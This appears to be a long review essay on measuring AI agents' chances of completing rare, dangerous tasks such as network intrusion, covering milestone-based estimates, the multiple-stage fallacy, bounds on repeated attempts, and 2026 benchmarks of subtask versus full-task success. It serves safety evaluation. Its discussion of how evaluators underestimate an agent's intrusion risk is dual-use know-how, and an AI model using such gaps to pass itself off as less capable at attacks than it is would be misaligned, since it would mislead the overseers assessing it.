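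Phuong and colleagues designed their methods for much harder tasks than most of these. Only the program-editing task had a success rate below 25 per cent. On that task, the milestone estimate was a thirtieth of the rate for correct final answers, though that rate comes from just three successful runs. The size of the error is unknown for tasks that an agent completes only once in several thousand attempts.

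### Where the missing successes were

Højmark and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the milestone method leaving out alternative routes to completing the task. Extra runs don't correct the underestimate, because they only narrow the interval around the chance of success by the listed route.

Starting from the agent's own earlier states, instead of a human's, gives the right conditional rates for the listed route, but the estimate still leaves out alternative routes because the evaluator only continues the runs that passed the previous milestone. Suppose that 100 runs attempt the first milestone of an intrusion, logging in to a second server. Forty succeed, and half of the runs that continue from there reach the database, so the estimate is 20 per cent. If ten of the other sixty runs would have found a forgotten administrator password and opened the database directly, the true success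 rate is 30 per cent. The evaluator misses those ten successes because it counts the runs as failures at the first milestone and doesn't continue them.

Similar methods in engineering avoid this problem. Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method to subset simulation, which, like multilevel splitting, estimates the chance of a rare event by multiplying the chances of less rare ones. A river, for example, has to reach four metres before it can reach five. An agent doesn't have to pass an evaluator's milestones in the same way. A crossword can be filled in from any corner, and the bugs in a large program may not need to be fixed in any particular order. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will then cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

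Some of the missing successes may instead be runs in which the agent completed every step but failed the stricter grading rule, which required it to submit each intermediate value. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 runs that ended with the right answer failed that rule, and the results don't show how many of them skipped a puzzle and how many solved it without submitting the answer properly. The distinction hardly matters for a safety assessment, because an agent that steals data without reporting its progress has still stolen the data. It does matter for fixing the method, because better grading could recover the runs with improperly submitted answers but not the runs that skipped a puzzle.

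The full runs also used the same instructions as the milestone runs, including where to submit intermediate results, so the agents knew the evaluator's route throughout. An agent without these instructions might stray from that route more often, or fail more often for lack of guidance.

For "Implement paper", the bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to only one route. It also depends on golden solutions, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The forty failures are good evidence that the 2023 models were poor at those four steps, but much weaker evidence for the specific figure of 1 in 2,700.

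### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have argued about a similar error for longer. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had Trump at 74 per cent. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to argue that people should not forecast this way at all. He conceded that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, but objected to the 50 per cent for each late stage because it did not account for how much Trump's earlier victories would show about his strength.

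Yudkowsky identified three ways in which such forecasts come out too low:

- Forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities, or try to use conditional ones but fail to imagine how different the world would look if every earlier stage had gone well.
- They overlook alternative routes, so that some of the listed stages need not happen.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Ten stages at a cautious 90 per cent each come to 35 per cent, and a sceptic can push the answer lower by listing more stages.

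Yudkowsky also cited a "ridiculous and egregious" example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman, blogging as jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional from the start and that he could see only one serious route to revival. He said he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add extra stages. He agreed that it is hard to imagine a run of surprising successes properly, but he thought that breaking a forecast into steps was still better than guessing the total. He pointed out that businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many people will get through each step towards a purchase. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, was quoted as saying that the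 top forecasters used the method all the time.

The online encyclopedia entry *multiple stage fallacy* describes the idea as a "purported" fallacy. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. In *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, TFD points out that someone who lists many separate ways for an event to happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will arrive at a total that is too high. Knowing about the fallacy is also not enough to work out how much to correct for it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares multiplied 85, 95 and 95 per cent to get a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with Joe Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Soares thought his result was a little too low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy, but he gave no corrected figure.

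The forecasting debate has relied mostly on examples, and a single surprising election can't settle it. Agents can attempt the same task hundreds of times, so evaluators can test the three criticisms separately. The results of Højmark and colleagues count against a blanket rejection of multiplying, since the products closely matched the full runs when the milestones really were compulsory. Their results strongly support the second criticism. The first has less force for evaluators than for forecasters, because evaluators can measure how an agent performs after earlier successes, while forecasters have to imagine it.

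The third criticism also applies to measured rates when there are few runs, because the prior then has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose an agent passes all ten runs at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. The uniform prior then gives an average plausible rate of 11 in 12 for each step. The product over 32 steps is 6 per cent, and the upper end of the 97.5 per cent interval is 14 per cent. An agent that had not failed once in 320 runs would thus appear unlikely to complete the attack. An evaluator who wants a useful upper bound for a long task needs many more runs per step, or a prior that allows for steps that are all easy for the same reason.

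### What became of the method

Højmark and colleagues concluded that both methods underestimate success too much to be reliable, and recommended adapting techniques for sampling rare events from physics and chemistry. Several papers have since applied such techniques to language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that a model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the probability of any complete output is exactly the product of its token probabilities. The chain rule doesn't miss alternative routes here, because an output can't skip its own tokens. But a huge number of outputs may count as the event, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on the probability of the event. For an agent, the probability of a whole run also depends on how the computer responds to each command.

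These methods need a measure of progress towards the event to find the outputs that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is aimed at agents, uses a score that ranks samples by how close they are to the event. Such a score can replace a fixed list of milestones, since a run can advance by any route that raises it. The ideal score would be the probability that the event will eventually happen, given the text so far. But before the first token, this is the probability the evaluator wants to know, and training a model to predict it would require many examples of an event that almost never occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches among the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and estimates how much probability lies in the region that produces the event. Searches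 that only find one instance of a failure do not provide that estimate.

Milestones have proved more useful for finding where agents fail. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses checkpoints in long security tasks to separate runs in which an agent reached the point where it needed an ability from runs in which it didn't. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information from earlier in the task. The checkpoints showed that in most of the failed runs, it had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse.

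## What does failure at every milestone prove about repeated attempts?

The bound of 1 in 2,700 for "Implement paper" applies to one complete run, but a deployed agent may make many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day, so behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still appear in use. If each run had an independent 1 in 2,700 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 per cent after 27 runs and a half after about 1,900.

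This arithmetic assumes that every run starts from nothing, but an agent that fails at the third milestone may still have what it gained at the first two. In an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how much difference that makes. They start from a "clean sheet", a record in which the agent failed every test from every prepared state, and ask how many attempts in real use such a record can cover. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so a complete run through four milestones takes four attempts.

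### What a failure erases

Suppose a task has k required milestones, the agent passes each with probability p on any attempt, and it can make B attempts in total.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all k milestones in a row. A streak of k successes can begin at any of B − k + 1 positions, and each has probability pᵏ. Adding these probabilities gives an upper limit of (B − k + 1)pᵏ on the chance of at least one such streak, which is close to Bpᵏ when B is much larger than k.

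If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, a failure costs it only the attempt. It finishes as soon as k of its attempts have succeeded, wherever they fall in the sequence. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, and the chance that all the chosen ones succeed is again pᵏ. When the risks are small, the two results are:

Full reset: P(full-task success) ≈ Bpᵏ

Progress kept: P(full-task success) ≈ (Bp)ᵏ / k!

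Suppose an agent faces four milestones, has a 0.001 chance of success at each, and makes 100 attempts. Under full reset, the risk that it completes all four is 100 × 0.001⁴, or 1 in 10 billion. If it keeps its progress, the risk is 0.1⁴/24, or about 1 in 240,000, roughly 40,000 times higher. The agent is equally good at each milestone in both cases, but a streak of four has only 97 places to begin, while there are 3.9 million ways to place four successes among 100 attempts. More attempts widen the gap, since doubling them doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

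Most real tasks probably fall between these cases, because some failures end an intrusion and others only delay it. If the agent keeps its progress only once it has passed the second of the four milestones, the risk in the example is about 49 times the risk under full reset.

How an attacker divides its computing budget also matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes between one long run, in which an agent can explore and fix its mistakes, and several shorter, separate runs. Separate runs resemble full reset, while a long run is closer to keeping progress because the agent can keep its earlier work and return to the step that failed.

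### What forty failures cover

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to the forty failures on "Implement paper", ten at each of four milestones. An agent that passed each milestone 8.8 per cent of the time would still fail all forty tests about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.912⁴⁰). The method rules out any set of pass rates that would make forty failures less likely than this 2.5 per cent, which gives it a confidence level of 97.5 per cent. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four pass rates is largest when they are all equal, at 0.088⁴ or about 1 in 16,600.

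Under full reset, the risk over B attempts is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk, because a winning streak can begin only when the agent is back at the start, and some attempts are used up in failed runs that had already passed a milestone or two. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185 attempts.

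If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only ten attempts, although the evaluators made forty to obtain it. With success rates of 8.8 per cent, an agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of four successes in ten attempts and a 1.2 per cent chance in eleven. The limit of ten is not evidence that the agent would succeed soon after the tenth attempt, since its true success rates may be zero.

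The product, 1 in 16,600, and the published bound, 1 in 2,700, come from the same forty failures. The published bound is Bayesian, while the newer limit is a guarantee about the procedure. If an agent's risk is above 1 per cent, the procedure will wrongly clear it at most 2.5 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's true rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't compare the two, but for independent complete runs, their method covers 166 runs at a total risk of 1 per cent, while the published bound covers 27. The choice of statistical method alone can change the answer sixfold, so neither figure can be treated as a precise measurement.

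The number of attempts covered also depends heavily on the test's design. The table gives the largest number at 97.5 per cent confidence, using the simpler calculation for full reset. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| Test record and acceptable risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| Four milestones, ten failures at each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
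| Five failures at each | 15 | 6 |
| Twenty failures at each | 2,427 | 19 |
| Forty failures at each | 37,061 | 37 |
| Three milestones | 8 | 4 |
| Six milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
| 0.1% risk | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the number of tests covers about 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but only about twice as many if the agent keeps its progress. Adding two milestones, with twenty more failures in total across the two, raises the number of attempts covered under full reset about 1,300-fold. These figures, like the published bound, therefore depend on how finely the evaluator divides the task.

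In a long campaign, the amount of testing needed depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Running 16 million tests is impractical if each takes more than a moment.

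If the agent keeps some of its progress after a failure, the evaluator should concentrate tests on the longest stretch that the agent has to pass without failing. Suppose the agent can no longer lose its progress once it passes the third of four milestones. Given enough attempts, it will almost certainly pass the fourth, so tests there add little. With that many attempts, the best plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the first three milestones.

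### The conditions

The figures hold only if real use satisfies these conditions:

- The agent has to pass every milestone in order. It can't skip one or reach the goal by an alternative route.
- No progress survives a failure beyond what the evaluator assumed.
- Every attempt counts towards the budget.
- At every point, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate in the tests.

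Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with full runs and found that the first condition often fails. The second is easy to break without noticing. For example, the figure of 169 no longer applies if an evaluator assumes a full reset but the agent keeps a file of notes that saves it a step on the next attempt.

The last condition is the transport assumption when it links the tested rates to real use. It doesn't require attempts to be independent. The agent may keep a memory, change its strategy or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chance of success above the tested rate. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small language models tend to repeat a call right after seeing it fail. This dependence makes later attempts less likely to succeed, so the limit still holds.

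If an agent learns from its errors, its attempts are not independent, and tests from fresh starts can dangerously underestimate it. It may fail at a milestone ten times from ten fresh starts, yet pass on the third consecutive try because it learned what was wrong from the first two error messages. A prepared state written by a human can also put the agent at a disadvantage by leaving out details of the network that the agent would have found by exploring.

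Failed attempts also prove less if they were cut short. In AISI's tests of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network intrusion, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator stops each attempt early but an attacker lets the agent keep running, the attacker's agent may have a much higher chance of passing each milestone than the test results suggest.

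More failures from the same prepared states would make the estimates of the tested rates more precise, but they would not test the assumption about how those rates relate to the rates in real use. A record with no successes is especially uninformative here, because the evaluator has never seen how the agent performs at the second milestone after passing the first on its own.

### One hidden factor behind every attempt

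It is not enough for the tested rates to be right on average, as a counterexample from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows. Suppose a task has two milestones, the agent keeps its progress, and one hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign. The factor might be whether the target's network has a misconfiguration that the agent knows how to exploit. With probability r the factor is favourable and every attempt succeeds; otherwise every attempt fails.

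An evaluator who tests each milestone in many fresh campaigns will correctly measure a success rate of r at both. Multiplying the rates gives r² for two attempts, but the agent completes the task with probability r, because it passes the first milestone only when the factor is favourable, and it is then certain to pass the second. If r is 0.1, the true risk is 0.1 and the calculated risk is 0.01. The transport assumption fails because the agent's chance of passing the second milestone is 100 per cent, not 10 per cent, once it has passed the first.

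A less extreme common cause has a weaker effect in the same direction, as in the earlier case of an agent whose reliability per step varied between runs.

For longer campaigns, the independent calculation can instead overstate the risk. In the two-milestone example, an agent facing an unfavourable factor never succeeds however often it tries, so the risk stays at 10 per cent, while the independent calculation exceeds 10 per cent by the sixth attempt. But the independent calculation understates the risk if the attacker can change targets. An attacker who switches target after each failure gets a new draw of the factor every time, and has a 41 per cent chance of completing the task within six attempts, compared with 11 per cent in the independent calculation.

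If an all-deciding factor were at work in "Implement paper", the evaluators would have gained almost nothing by splitting the task. The forty failures would show only that the factor is favourable at most 8.8 per cent of the time. The chance of passing all four milestones in four attempts could then also be 8.8 per cent, nearly 1,500 times the product of 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given the same limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to a similar result in software reliability by Bishop and Povyakalo, for systems that fail only when every component fails. Without an assumption about how the component failures depend on one another, testing the components separately gives no better a guarantee than testing the whole system.

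Nobody has shown that a single factor decides attempts at dangerous tasks so completely, but shared causes are easy to find in ordinary tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how ten models handled 280 chains of twenty coding requests. If the models had failed independently at their own rates, the expected number of chains completed by all ten on the first attempt would have been about 0.3, and the expected number completed by none about 0.2. The actual numbers were 46 and 44. Every model failed all eight of its attempts on nineteen chains. Much of this agreement must come from some chains being harder than others, which is a milder problem than a factor that varies unseen between campaigns. But if difficulty varies, a success rate averaged over many targets can still be far too low for the target an attacker chooses.

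Records of full runs can help detect such dependence. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a model of states and transitions to logs of agent runs, and tests whether earlier steps still affect what happens next once the current state is known. It validates the method on controlled data and leaves logs from standard agent benchmarks for future work.

### What an evaluator may claim

An evaluator could claim, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing "Implement paper" within 169 attempts. The claim holds only if the four milestones are unavoidable, every failure sends the agent back to the start, and its chance at each milestone never exceeds its tested rate. It is also specific to the model, the scaffold and the token budget for each attempt. An evaluator who doesn't know what a failure erases should use the figure of 10 instead of 169,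 since keeping progress can never lower the agent's chance of completion.

The evaluator also has to fix the milestones and the number of tests before seeing any results. Adding tests until the results look good enough, or dropping a milestone that the agent passed, would invalidate the confidence level. The rule behind these figures applies only when the agent fails every test, so the evaluator could not have used it if the agent had passed even one of the forty.

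The forty failures don't show that the agent can't do the task, or that it is safe to deploy however many attempts it makes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say the main risk of their work is that its limits will be used as unconditional safety claims, and they present the reanalysis as a conditional calculation from which they draw no conclusions about the Gemini models. A developer who wants to rely on the 169 attempts needs separate evidence that failures erase progress and that success at one milestone doesn't make the next one easier.

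## Why do agents that pass most subtasks still fail the full task?

In several 2026 benchmarks, agents pass nearly nine in ten subtasks but complete only half, or in some cases a fifth, of their full tasks. Part of this gap arises because each task has many required subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

### What each benchmark counted

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hospital paperwork, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. The agents worked across simulated patient records, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The 135 tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask. When Claude Opus 4.6 received each page as a structured list of buttons and fields, it passed 89.7 per cent of subtasks and completed 51.9 per cent of tasks. When it worked from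 screenshots through Anthropic's computer-use tool, it passed 78.4 per cent of subtasks and completed 36.3 per cent of tasks.

*FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated about 6,000 command-line tasks for training agents, with an average of 22.8 automatic checks per task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4 per cent of the checks, but passed every check in only 1,270 of 6,066 completed runs (20.9 per cent). On the long office tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a partial score of 54.8 per cent but completed 20.6 per cent of tasks.

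These three benchmarks score subtasks within full runs. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tests the parts separately. Each of its 57 tasks requires a program that turns scientific measurements, such as those from a CT scanner, into an image. The program has to prepare the data, model the physics of the measurement and solve for the image. In one test, the AI model writes the functions for each stage, and the evaluators check each one on inputs recorded from a working program. Claude Opus 4.6 got 86.3 per cent of 1,437 functions right, but got every function right in only 13 of the 57 tasks (22.8 per cent).

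### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

If every subtask were equally likely to fail and failures were independent, the full-task completion rate would be the subtask success rate raised to the power of the number of subtasks. The table compares each result with this prediction. The "matching number" is the number of subtasks per task at which the predicted completion rate equals the observed one. The last column gives the predicted rate at the benchmark's actual average number of subtasks.

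| Source and model | Subtasks passed | Tasks completed | Real average number | Matching number | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 with structured pages | 89.7% | 51.9% | 12.6 | 6.0 | 25% |
| Bedi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 with computer-use tool | 78.4% | 36.3% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 5% |
| Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.4% | 20.9% | 22.8 | 14.0 | 8% |
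| *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 27.3 | 2.6 | Almost 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, separate functions | 86.3% | 22.8% | 25.2 | 10.0 | 2% |

In every row, the agent completed more tasks than we would expect if subtasks failed independently, so a large gap between subtask and full-task success doesn't by itself show that an agent is bad at connecting the parts. The last row is further evidence of this. The evaluators supply the solver's input there, so a mistake in preparing the data can't spoil it, yet the gap is about as wide as in the command-line tasks.

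The mismatch between the real and matching numbers shows that failures are concentrated in some tasks. One reason is that a single mistake can fail several checks, as Shi and colleagues point out. Another is that some tasks are much harder than others. In a sample of 100 of their tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 27 per cent of individual attempts and solved 35 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 61 per cent.

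Differences in task length can also make the completion rate differ from the formula's prediction, even when failures within each run are independent. Suppose an agent passes 90 per cent of subtasks, and half of its tasks have five subtasks while the other half have twenty. It completes about 36 per cent of the tasks, but the formula predicts 27 per cent when applied to the average length of 12.5 subtasks. The matching number therefore can't measure how strongly failures within a run depend on one another.

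The figures for partial success are also less exact than they look. The checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* carry different weights, so its partial score isn't the share of checkpoints that the agent passed. In HealthAdminBench, the rates for the six types of subtask imply an overall rate of 82.5 per cent for the computer-use version, not 78.4 per cent, perhaps because the lower figure averages over tasks. The higher figure would raise the matching number to 5.3, still less than half the real number.

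Scoring errors can also accumulate across subtasks. Another language model judged 521 of the HealthAdminBench subtasks, nearly four per task, and disagreed with human reviewers in 8 of 120 reviews. If the judge wrongly failed 3 per cent of correct answers, about one in nine fully correct runs would be scored as a failure.

In the command-line tasks, 54 per cent of failed runs missed only one or two checks. Independent failures at the same average rate would produce a similar figure, about 52 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the agents were close to success. The number of missed checks also doesn't show how hard a run would be to repair. Shi and colleagues note that one failed check may represent a critical requirement.

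An agent with a higher average subtask pass rate can still complete fewer full tasks. On HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use tool passed more subtasks than the Claude agent (82.8 per cent against 78.4 per cent) but completed fewer tasks (26.7 per cent against 36.3 per cent). GPT-5.4 was better at writing notes and at clinical reasoning. Claude was better at final actions, such as submitting a form or sending a fax, which nearly every task includes. Claude's advantage there may partly explain why it completed more tasks, but the published rates don't show which failures occurred in the same tasks.

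### Help from the evaluator's plan

A list of subtasks is already a plan, so an agent that receives one has less to work out. In the function tests of Chen and colleagues, the model starts with a reference plan, a description of each function and the tests that the function must pass. In the full task, it has to choose the method itself. When asked only for a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 produced one that experts approved in full in only 29 of the 57 tasks. The function tests therefore skip a step that the model failed about half the time.

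In the HealthAdminBench results in the table, the agents had some of this help even on full tasks, in the form of guidance on using the simulated systems. A published example of the guidance lists which tabs of the patient record count towards the score and the order in which to visit them, and includes an instruction to download all documents before leaving the records system. Bedi and colleagues found that such guidance consistently improved results and raised full-task success more than subtask success.

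They also trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on runs in which an agent had followed step-by-step instructions for 100 tasks. Without those instructions, the trained model completed 40 per cent of 35 new tasks, compared with 17 per cent before training and 26 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The test was small and the new tasks used the same simulated systems, but the result suggests that knowing the workflow accounted for much of the difference.

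Giving agents a more general plan had much less effect. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents on tasks such as setting an alarm or adding a contact, each in several apps with the same function. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from the instruction, without seeing the app. Five agents then attempted each task with and without the list, which gave 5,165 matched pairs of runs.

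The list raised the success rate from 37.8 to 40.9 per cent in five categories (text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks) and lowered it from 18.3 to 14.8 per cent in the other five (to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars). Both changes were statistically significant. Over all the pairs, the success rate fell by about half a percentage point. In the categories that improved, one small agent gained 9.6 percentage points, while the other four each gained between 0.7 and 2.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

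The list gave the steps but not where to find the controls in an unfamiliar app. In the categories that improved, the gain was 6.2 points on apps from an older benchmark and 2.3 points on new apps, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Tran and colleagues caution that a failure with the list doesn't rule out a planning problem, because the list may have been incomplete or wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an evaluator's plan, which is usually based on a known solution in the same environment. It does show that merely dividing an instruction into sub-goals doesn't reliably help an agent complete the task.

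It is hard to tell from a failed run whether planning was at fault. Tran and colleagues had two language models label the same failures. For almost every agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed most failures to planning, while a Qwen model mostly attributed them to finding the right control or carrying out the action. The two models' labels matched human labels in only 45 and 36 per cent of cases. Automatic counts of why agents fail may thus depend heavily on which model labels the failures.

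### Mistakes that the agent does not repair

A mistake does the most damage when later steps build on it and nothing reveals it. One task set by Chen and colleagues is to use laser light bounced off a wall to reconstruct a scene hidden around a corner. The sensor records the light's intensity, but the standard method needs its amplitude, so the program has to correct for distance and then take a square root. None of the plans from seven models included both operations correctly. A program that skips them still runs and produces a plausible image, so the agent gets no error message that would send it back to the first stage.

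The tests of separate functions caught similar mistakes. In an MRI task, every model left out a correction for how sensitive the scanner's coils were to different parts of the body. Their functions returned data of the right size and type but made some regions too dark and others too bright. Such errors, in which a function uses the wrong scale, sign or other convention, accounted for 42 per cent of failures in these tests. In a full run, an error like this passes into every later calculation.

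Agents also spend little effort correcting their own mistakes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7 per cent of its activity on recovering from errors and repairing them. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2 per cent on recovery and about 3 per cent on repair. A low share could mean that an agent made few mistakes, but these agents left most tasks incomplete. The figures don't show how many more tasks they would have completed by spending longer on repairs.

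In HealthAdminBench, agents often discovered late in a task that they needed something from the patient record. Bedi and colleagues observe that people can go back for it, but agents rarely did and often ran out of steps. Going back can also mean losing work, since leaving an insurer's form halfway through erases what has been done on it. A test that starts from a prepared state, with the right documents supplied, would miss this problem.

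### Information that gets lost between steps

Agents sometimes fail the full task because they find a fact but no longer have it when they need it. The HealthAdminBench agents could usually see only their recent steps, so Bedi and colleagues gave them a place to keep notes. The agents often didn't write down important details and then lacked them when filling in a form.

In other tasks, the agent has to notice that a fact has changed. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent must prepare an expenses claim by following a written guide, matching receipts to bank records and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to work out unstated facts, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting records or respond to changes during the task.

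An agent could still score badly on such a task for another reason, so the researchers also recorded whether the agent encountered the difficulty in each run. If it used a shortcut to avoid the difficulty, they counted the run as one where it had not encountered it.

The length of a run also seems to make information harder to use. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on web agents that completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks, but less than 10 per cent when the same tasks were placed within a longer history. The necessary information still fit within the text the model could read, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive actions. Because the tasks were otherwise the same, this is better evidence of a memory or attention problem than a comparison of short and long tasks would be.

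Completion rates in *OSWorld 2.0* also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks. Lost information may explain some of the decline in completion rates, but long tasks also tend to have more requirements.

### Stopping and checking

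An agent can do almost all of the work and then submit it without noticing what is missing. Shi and colleagues found that agents that narrowly failed the command-line tasks had often produced the main file the user wanted, but with a wrong value in one field or without a secondary file. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also skipped final checks and sometimes guessed when they should have asked the user.

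The value of checking is clearest when a separate program does it. Albayaydh and colleagues review results from TravelPlanner, which asks for travel itineraries that satisfy many constraints. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6 per cent of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 per cent, and the best system that combined such models with external checkers and critics reached about 65 per cent. This improvement suggests that models can often correct a plan once a checker or critic identifies the fault, although some of it may have come from other differences between the systems.

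Without such a checker, extra attempts may help little. The same review describes a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had worked. This is a serious limitation when an agent has to submit a single answer, but it matters much less to an attacker who can see whether an attempt succeeded.

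Agents differ in when they stop. Bedi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give up when it struggled, while other models continued until they ran out of steps. A stronger model may have the reverse problem. On *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks average 9.2 subgoals that must be completed in order, Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal and then kept taking irrelevant actions for more than 50 steps, which could undo correct work.

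### How well do separate tests predict the whole?

Chen and colleagues directly compared tests of parts with tests of the whole. For each of the 57 imaging tasks, they recorded whether Claude Opus 4.6 had written a correct plan, whether all its functions had passed when tested separately, and whether it succeeded when it built the whole program itself. The table gives the number of full-task successes in each group.

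| | Plan correct | Plan incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| All functions correct | 5 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| At least one function incorrect | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

When the plan and all the functions were correct, the model still failed two of seven tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to integration errors. To build the whole program, the model had to keep variable names, data shapes and the connections between files consistent, and neither the plan reviews nor the function tests measured this.

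The groups are small, so their success rates are uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be about 29 to 96 per cent for the group with five successes in seven tasks, and about 3 to 35 per cent for the group with three in 22. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it may partly reflect task difficulty, because an agent is more likely to produce a good plan, correct functions and a working program when the task is easier.

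The model completed 17 full tasks, including 12 where it had failed at least one of the separate tests. In three of those 12, it had produced neither a correct plan nor a full set of correct functions in those tests. The model could therefore recover from failures in the separate tests, and an evaluator who took a failed part as proof that it couldn't do the full task would have been wrong about all 12.

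Feedback explains some of the recoveries. In the full task, the model could run and revise its program for up to five rounds. In one CT task, its separate functions used the wrong geometric convention and scale. When it ran the full program, it used the error messages and a poor score to produce a version in which the parts worked together. The task with the hidden scene lacked this kind of feedback.

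Other successes came from using a different method. In a task to reconstruct a changing image of a black hole, the model did not use the recommended way of representing motion and instead treated each frame as a slightly noisy copy of the last. The test images changed slowly enough for this simpler method to pass. Some function tests were also stricter than the full-task test. They required near-perfect numerical agreement with the reference program, while the final image only had to come within about 10 per cent of the reference program's quality.

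A correct plan appeared to matter more than correct functions. The model completed 45 per cent of tasks when its plan was correct and 14 per cent when it was not. It completed 46 per cent when its functions were correct and 25 per cent when they were not. The sample is too small to establish that the gap for plans is larger than the gap for functions, but an evaluator who supplies the plan may be removing one of the hardest parts of the task.

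### Does the gap narrow in newer models?

*OSWorld 2.0* offers the best comparison because several models have both a partial score and a completion rate. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) adds results for two later computer-use models. In this table, the matching number is again the number of independent subtasks that would produce the observed completion rate if the partial score were the chance of passing each one. "Batched" means that the model could take several actions before looking at the screen again.

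| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed | Matching number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 48.9% | 18.2% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 54.8% | 20.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 49.5% | 13.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen-CUA | 48.4% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
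| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 2.5 |

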